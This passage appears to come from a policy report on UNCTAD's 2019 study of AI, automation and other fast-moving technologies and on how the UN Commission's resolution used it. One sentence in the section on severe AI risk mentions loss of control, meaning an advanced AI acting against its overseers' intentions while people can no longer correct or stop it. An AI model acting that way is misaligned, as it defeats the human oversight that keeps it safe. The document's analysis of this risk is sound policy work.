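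The report also raised concerns about platform work, which people find through apps and websites. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so the first successful one tends to win the whole market. Workers may have to compete with job seekers worldwide, which weakens their bargaining position and pushes down pay. UNCTAD cited research by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, which found that platforms often failed to provide reasonable pay, a predictable income or standard protections.

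In response, UNCTAD proposed lifelong learning and stronger social protection. Its example for training was the European Union's New Skills Agenda, which aims to improve courses, make qualifications comparable across borders and tell people which skills employers want. UNCTAD also wanted new kinds of safety net for people who could not adapt, and mentioned Finland's 2017–2018 trial of a partial basic income. Both examples come from rich countries, and UNCTAD acknowledged that developing countries needed experiments of their own.

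Retraining is also limited by the number of skilled jobs available. UNCTAD's published study explains this with an image from the economist James Galbraith, who compares the jobs in an economy to the floors of a building. Education prepares people for the upper floors but does not add space there. If skilled jobs are scarce, graduates take work below their level and push less educated people further down. On this view, training will help only if the economy also creates skilled jobs, which is why UNCTAD kept returning to innovation policy.

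### Divides between countries and between women and men

People in developed countries were more than four times as likely to use the internet as people in the least developed ones. Since most of the new technologies need a connection, UNCTAD expected this gap to widen economic differences. Poorer countries could "leapfrog" older technologies, but mainly by adopting what others had developed.

The published study explains why the gains tend to stay with the developers. A company that brings a radically new product to market has a temporary monopoly on it, and the resulting wealth builds up in regions that already have skilled people. Policy can counteract this. For example, HIV drugs were too expensive for many people in poorer countries until governments used patent law assertively and an international campaign brought prices down. The Secretary-General's report does not include this example,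 and it barely discusses the dispute over access and intellectual property that had divided the General Assembly.

UNCTAD also called for more international support. It pointed out that information and communications technology received 3 per cent of Aid for Trade, which helps developing countries to trade, in 2002–2005 but only 1.2 per cent in 2015. However, according to the published study, annual aid for this technology rose from a baseline of about $500 million to between $650 million and $700 million in 2006–2015. Its share must have fallen because other aid grew faster.

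Few of the people developing the new technologies were women. Women made up 12 per cent of leading machine-learning researchers and filled a third of entry-level positions in technology companies. UNCTAD concluded that women might miss out on the growing demand for skills in these technologies and would have little influence on what the industry built.

The 12 per cent figure comes from an article in the magazine *Wired*. UNCTAD also relied on the news site The Verge for information on the use of machine learning to predict the output of wind farms, and on a blog about electric-car sales for the claim that such cars had doubled their market share in China in a year. These facts may all be right, but delegates would probably have expected a report under the Secretary-General's name to use official statistics or research.

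### Bias, opacity, privacy and gene editing

According to the report, an AI system that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them, and may apply it to far more people than any single official could. UNCTAD was concerned about such bias in predictive policing, recruitment and access to financial services.

Opacity is a separate problem, because even an unbiased system may be impossible to explain. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, adjusts a very large number of numerical settings during training, and people cannot simply read the reason for a decision from them. UNCTAD was most concerned about this in health, public services and consumer advertising. It did not propose specific remedies for bias or opacity, such as testing systems for bias before public bodies use them.

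The report's examples on privacy are more concrete. A company can analyse smart electricity meter readings to work out which appliances a household owns and when it uses them. Data from fitness trackers and medical records could affect a person's insurance or job prospects if it reaches third parties.

The gene-editing technique CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place and cause permanent damage. Regulators may be unable to identify a modified organism after its release, which would make modified crops hard to label. It was still unclear how patents on the technology would affect small farmers.

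### The case for shared assessment and shared norms

UNCTAD argued that technology threatened to change faster than governments could adapt. It recommended foresight, along with technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely effects early enough to avoid learning only by trial and error. Like the Vienna panel, it wanted an international arrangement to help developing countries do this work. The arrangement would bring together experts from different disciplines to work out what new developments meant for low- and middle-income countries. UNCTAD noted that countries rarely carried out foresight together.

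The best support for this idea is the published study's example of nanoscale particles. When scientists became concerned that these particles might harm workers and the environment, international experts collected and evaluated the safety data for specific products. Countries such as South Africa could use the results without having to run their own testing programmes or rely entirely on particular countries' expertise. But while a safety test gives much the same result everywhere, the effect of automation on jobs depends on local wages, skills and industries, so each country would still have a lot of work to do after a shared assessment.

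Foresight is also unreliable. UNCTAD observed in the published study that new technologies tend to look threatening at first, that many of the most drastic predicted changes never happen, and that the uses of the most disruptive technologies are the hardest to predict. This is a reason to repeat assessments regularly and check old forecasts against results. The Secretary-General's report does not discuss how accurate past foresight has been, or who would fund and run an international body.

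UNCTAD argued for a common discussion of norms. It counted more than 30 sets of principles for AI, from academics, campaigners, governments and companies. These differed in emphasis and sometimes conflicted, which UNCTAD took as a sign that the world needed a more coherent framework. It also wanted the least developed countries to take part, because they would feel the consequences of technologies they had no role in developing.

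Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, whose work UNCTAD cites, took a somewhat different view. They argued in 2019 that conflict between the principles was the harder problem, for example when using more personal data would improve a service but reduce privacy. A single global list would contain the same conflicts. Governments would still have to decide which value should give way in a particular case, and UNCTAD did not suggest how.

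### Severe AI risk

The report refers to very severe risks only once, in passing, in its closing part, where UNCTAD mentioned "possible unintended consequences for the future of humanity and the planet". It did not say what the consequences might be or connect them to AI in particular. It also did not analyse loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system that was acting against their intentions.

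The subject was known in the UN at the time. ESCAP had put "the existential risk for mankind" first in its 2018 list of ethical issues in AI, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. Its contribution to the Vienna panel included Japan's draft guidelines for AI developers, which have a principle on keeping systems controllable. UNCTAD's footnotes list the Asilomar AI Principles and the charter of the AI company OpenAI. Both deal with systems more capable than people, but UNCTAD cited them only as evidence that many sets of principles existed.

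The Assembly's request probably explains much of the omission. The Assembly had asked about the SDGs, none of which concerns such a risk, and most governments that replied to the questionnaire wrote about their own development programmes. When Sirimanne presented the report in May, she called for a "painfully honest discussion" of the good and bad effects of new technologies, according to Digital Watch's *Rapid technological change is a double-edged sword*. The risks on her slides for the Commission were uncertain effects on employment, wider divides, bioethics, privacy, safety and security, and biased or opaque algorithms.

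## What did the Commission decide in May 2019, and what came of it?

The Commission took note of the Secretary-General's report and agreed a resolution that kept much of the report's advice on national policy. It did not take up the proposal for an international mechanism to assess new technologies. Instead, it reused wording from the year before, under which the Commission would explore "ways and means" of carrying out international assessments.

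### The session in Geneva

The session had two round tables on rapid technological change. According to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report on the twenty-second session* (2019), television presenter Julia Sieger of France 24 moderated the first on the afternoon of 13 May. The speakers were Jacob Corn, a genome biologist from Zurich; David Grier, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society; and Kriti Sharma of Sage, who had also spoken in Vienna. Ministers from Botswana and Zambia joined the discussion.

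The concept note for the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development listed six questions for the afternoon. They included what good practice looks like in writing a national AI strategy, how far, if at all, policy could influence the direction of a technology, and how new technologies could spread quickly to countries that were neither leaders nor early adopters.

Tjoa, the Commission's chair, moderated the second round table the next day. Two of its four speakers, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Donald Gotterbarn, an emeritus professor at East Tennessee State University, worked on AI and computer ethics. The other two were Miltos Ladikas, from a German institute for technology assessment, and Susan Cozzens, who had helped to draft the issues paper. The panel suited the report's two main international proposals, on shared assessment and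 shared norms. The official record lists the speakers but not their arguments, so it doesn't show whether they changed any delegate's mind.

The clash with the STI Forum in New York had a visible effect. The forum's co-chairs addressed the Commission by video message.

On 17 May the Commission took note of the Secretary-General's report, which in UN usage means that members received it without committing to anything in it. The Commission therefore endorsed only the recommendations that delegates wrote into the resolution. Tjoa had prepared that text through informal consultations. Delegates received it in English only and learned that it had no implications for the UN's programme budget. The Economic and Social Council adopted it on 23 July as resolution 2019/25.

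### How much of the report reached the resolution

Most of the resolution's content predated the report. The Commission regularly sends the Council a text titled "Science, technology and innovation for development", and it builds each one on the last. Resolution 2019/25 contains 53 recommendations, most of them repeated with little or no change from the 46 in resolution 2018/29. Only four of the 53 both match a recommendation in the report and address a subject that no 2018 recommendation covered.

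| Recommendation in the March report | Council resolution, July 2019 | Council resolution, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should support research on rapid technological change and fit their strategies for it into national development plans | Kept | Similar request, for renewable energy |
| Governments should carry out technology assessment and foresight to encourage debate | Kept almost word for word | Foresight only |
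| The international community should work towards defining a mechanism for assessment and foresight, to help developing countries | The Commission should explore "ways and means" of international assessments and foresight | Same formula, applied to other subjects |
| The international community should explore how a global discussion could deal with normative challenges | Governments should consider joining a global discussion of "all aspects" of rapid technological change | Nothing comparable |
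| The Commission should support collaboration on policy learning, skills and technology development | Kept almost word for word | Nothing comparable |
| Governments should apply a gender lens to science policy | General wording kept | Already present |
| The international community should use online platforms to share knowledge | No equivalent | No equivalent |

"Ways and means" was already standard wording before 2019, so its use is not clear evidence that delegates negotiated down the proposed mechanism. The General Assembly had used the phrase in December 2017, when it encouraged governments to explore national, regional and international assessments, and the Council had given the Commission the same task in 2018. The Secretary-General's report also contains the phrase, a few pages before it recommends the mechanism. In 2019 the Commission kept the old sentence but changed the subjects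 at the end from renewable energy and digital skills to sustainable development and resilient communities.

A mechanism would presumably have needed staff, a budget and a duty to produce something, whereas the Commission could explore ways and means indefinitely. It had already had a year to do so, and the 2019 resolution does not mention any result. The sentence in the resolution also omits the mechanism's purpose of helping developing countries. However, the report itself had only suggested working "toward defining" a mechanism.

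The same sentence contains one ambitious phrase, about discussing "models of governance" for new areas of science and technology. The phrase also dates from 2018, so the Commission's report on AI and automation cannot have prompted it.

The recommendation on norms changed more. UNCTAD had wanted a discussion of ethical questions in particular, consistent with the 2030 Agenda. The resolution instead refers to a discussion of "all aspects", which can include ethics but could equally be about investment or broadband. The commitment is also very weak, because the resolution encourages governments "to consider taking the following actions", and this action is itself only "to consider engaging" in a discussion.

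In the preamble, the Commission drew more on what the report said about technology's benefits than on what it said about the risks. It copied almost verbatim the five ways in which technology could speed up progress on the SDGs, from higher incomes to better planning tools, but left out the matching statement that technology can disrupt markets, deepen social divides and raise normative questions. On employment, the preamble refers to the new jobs and opportunities that technology creates. The Assembly had been more balanced in 2017, when it acknowledged that automation could disrupt labour markets. Later in the text, the Commission encourages governments to address what the digital economy means for labour markets, but it carried that line over unchanged from 2018.

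Neither of the two resolutions that the Commission sent to the Council names AI, although the Assembly had referred to it in resolution 73/17 six months earlier and the Commission had put AI specialists on both of its round tables. The general provisions on foresight and assessment apply to AI as much as to any other technology, so the omission did not stop governments from studying it. But the text leaves out the report's concerns about biased and unexplainable algorithms. It does cover privacy, and goes a little further than in 2018 by adding wording on protecting the personal data of poor and marginalised communities from misuse.

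In one respect, the Council's 2019 text was slightly weaker than its 2018 text. In 2018 the Council had encouraged governments "to ensure" that innovation was inclusive, especially for local communities, women and youth. In 2019 it replaced "to ensure" with "to encourage".

The annual rewriting also limits how long a recommendation lasts. The 2018 resolution had several provisions on renewable energy, which was then one of the Commission's themes. By 2019 the Commission had moved on to other subjects, and the new resolution left these provisions out, although countries needed renewable energy as much as before. The request for more research funding now applied to rapid technological change.

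### The American statement and technology transfer

The United States made a statement when the Commission adopted each of the two resolutions. The Commission's report does not record what the US delegate said, but a footnote to the agreed draft of 17 May refers readers to a written explanation of the US position.

The subject was probably technology transfer, which had divided the Assembly in 2017. The United States commented on the Commission's text of the previous year in its statement *Draft resolution on "Science, technology and innovation for development"* (2018). It repeated its objection to technology transfer that was not clearly voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, and applied the objection to knowledge sharing as well.

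The Commission had not removed the cause of that objection. Resolution 2019/25, like its predecessor, refers to technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms and conditions" without adding the word "voluntary". The companion resolution, on the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society, goes further and calls on everyone concerned to provide resources, training and "transfer of technology and knowledge" to developing countries, without stating any conditions.

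Both sides could accept this. Developing countries kept a reference to technology transfer, and the United States stated its objections for the record. But the Commission made no progress on the question, because the resolution repeats wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

### The case for a modest result

There are reasonable arguments for what the Commission did. Its members worked by consensus, so any firm proposal needed the consent of governments that had opposed new UN bodies from the start. A standing mechanism would also have been hard to reconcile with the Assembly's instruction to use existing resources, or with the assurance that the resolution cost nothing.

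The UN also already had bodies working on the subject, and another could well have duplicated their work. The Secretary-General's July 2019 report to the UN General Assembly describes the inter-agency team of the Technology Facilitation Mechanism as having more than 100 staff experts from 41 UN entities. The team's subgroup on new technologies had held a series of expert meetings, including one in Mexico City in April 2018 on AI, automation and the SDGs.

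The weakness of this argument is that the existing bodies had little money. The Technology Facilitation Mechanism's online platform, for example, was meant to connect people who need a technology with those who supply it. Four years after governments agreed to create it, it was still a demonstration version, based on the winning design from a crowdsourcing competition. The UN budget included no money to run it, so the Department of Economic and Social Affairs had to find funds elsewhere. Giving such bodies more tasks avoids duplication but does not fund any assessments.

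UNCTAD offered more practical help through national policy reviews, in which it examines a country's innovation system and advises its government. In May it presented preliminary findings on Ethiopia, Panama and Uganda. It found that policy still relied mostly on a "science-push" model, in which governments pay for research and expect useful products to follow. This supports the argument in the Secretary-General's report that countries need working links between researchers, firms and users.

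Such a review could also help a country judge what AI or automation would mean for its own industries. The Council encouraged UNCTAD, in the same words it had used in 2018, to look into whether foresight could be added to the reviews, perhaps as a separate chapter. It also encouraged UNCTAD to seek funding for more reviews and asked governments to contribute money and expertise voluntarily, so the number of countries that benefit depends on donors.

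The Commission's training work was on a similar scale. With the Chinese government, it held two courses in 2018, on innovation policy and on high-tech parks, for just over 30 experts and policymakers in total. It planned two more for 2019, along with a programme for 24 scientists from developing countries to work in China for six to twelve months. The courses were small, but they gave participants something definite, which can't be said of most of the 53 recommendations.

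### What the Assembly heard

The Secretary-General reported to the Assembly on 26 July, three days after the Council adopted the resolution. His report covers two years of UN work on science and technology, and five of its 88 paragraphs deal with the Commission's study of rapid technological change. Those five mostly repeat points from the March report, including the *Wired* figure on women in machine learning.

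He also listed the Commission's encouragement to governments to keep considering the subject, carry out assessments and foresight, and consider joining a global discussion. His list did not include the international mechanism he had recommended in March. When he mentioned international assessments, he cited the 2018 resolution.

Discussion of norms was meanwhile advancing elsewhere. In June 2019, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published its report, *The age of digital interdependence*. The report proposed nine values for digital cooperation, including inclusiveness, transparency and respect, and identified gaps in how governments and others worked together. The Secretary-General was preparing a consultation on its recommendations. The panel's 20 members came from government, business, universities and civil society. They probably found it easier to be specific because they did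 not have to negotiate each sentence with every government, but this also meant that no government was bound by what they wrote.

### A second year, and the later resolutions

The Commission continued with the subject, choosing "Harnessing rapid technological change for inclusive and sustainable development" as one of its two priority themes for 2020, with a new report from the Secretary-General. The other theme was space technology. The UN Economic and Social Council approved this agenda on the same day as the resolution, in a decision titled *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (2019). The new theme's title put more weight on who benefits, which had been the main concern of the sceptical discussion group in Vienna.

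The Council also encouraged the Commission to contribute to the high-level debate the Assembly had planned for its 2019–2020 session, and to the Assembly's review of progress a year later. Mexico's separate track in New York, which the United States had resisted, thus became part of the Commission's work plan.

The Council also continued to adopt the annual resolution. Its texts of July 2021 (resolution 2021/29) and July 2025 (resolution 2025/19) have the same title as those of 2018 and 2019 and, like them, begin by recognising the Commission as the UN's "torch-bearer" for science, technology and innovation. Work on technology assessment also continued after the theme ended, and in 2025 the Commission made foresight and assessment a priority theme in its own right.

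The General Assembly adopted further resolutions on rapid technological change in 2021 (75/316), in 2023 (77/320) and on 5 September 2025 (79/334). Unlike the 2017 resolution, the 2025 one went to a vote, and it passed with overwhelming but not unanimous support.

Ten days before that vote, the Assembly had settled the terms for a new expert body dealing only with AI. Resolution 79/325 provides for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Each year they are to write a report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, to inform policy without prescribing it. The report goes to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss it.

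The panel can build up its analysis from year to year, as the expert group that governments rejected in 2017 might have done. Its scope is narrower than that group's, since it does not cover biotechnology, robotics without AI or the other technologies on the Secretary-General's list, and it also excludes military uses of AI. None of the Commission's 2019 texts proposed such a panel. The panel also differs from the mechanism in the March report, which was meant particularly for developing countries.
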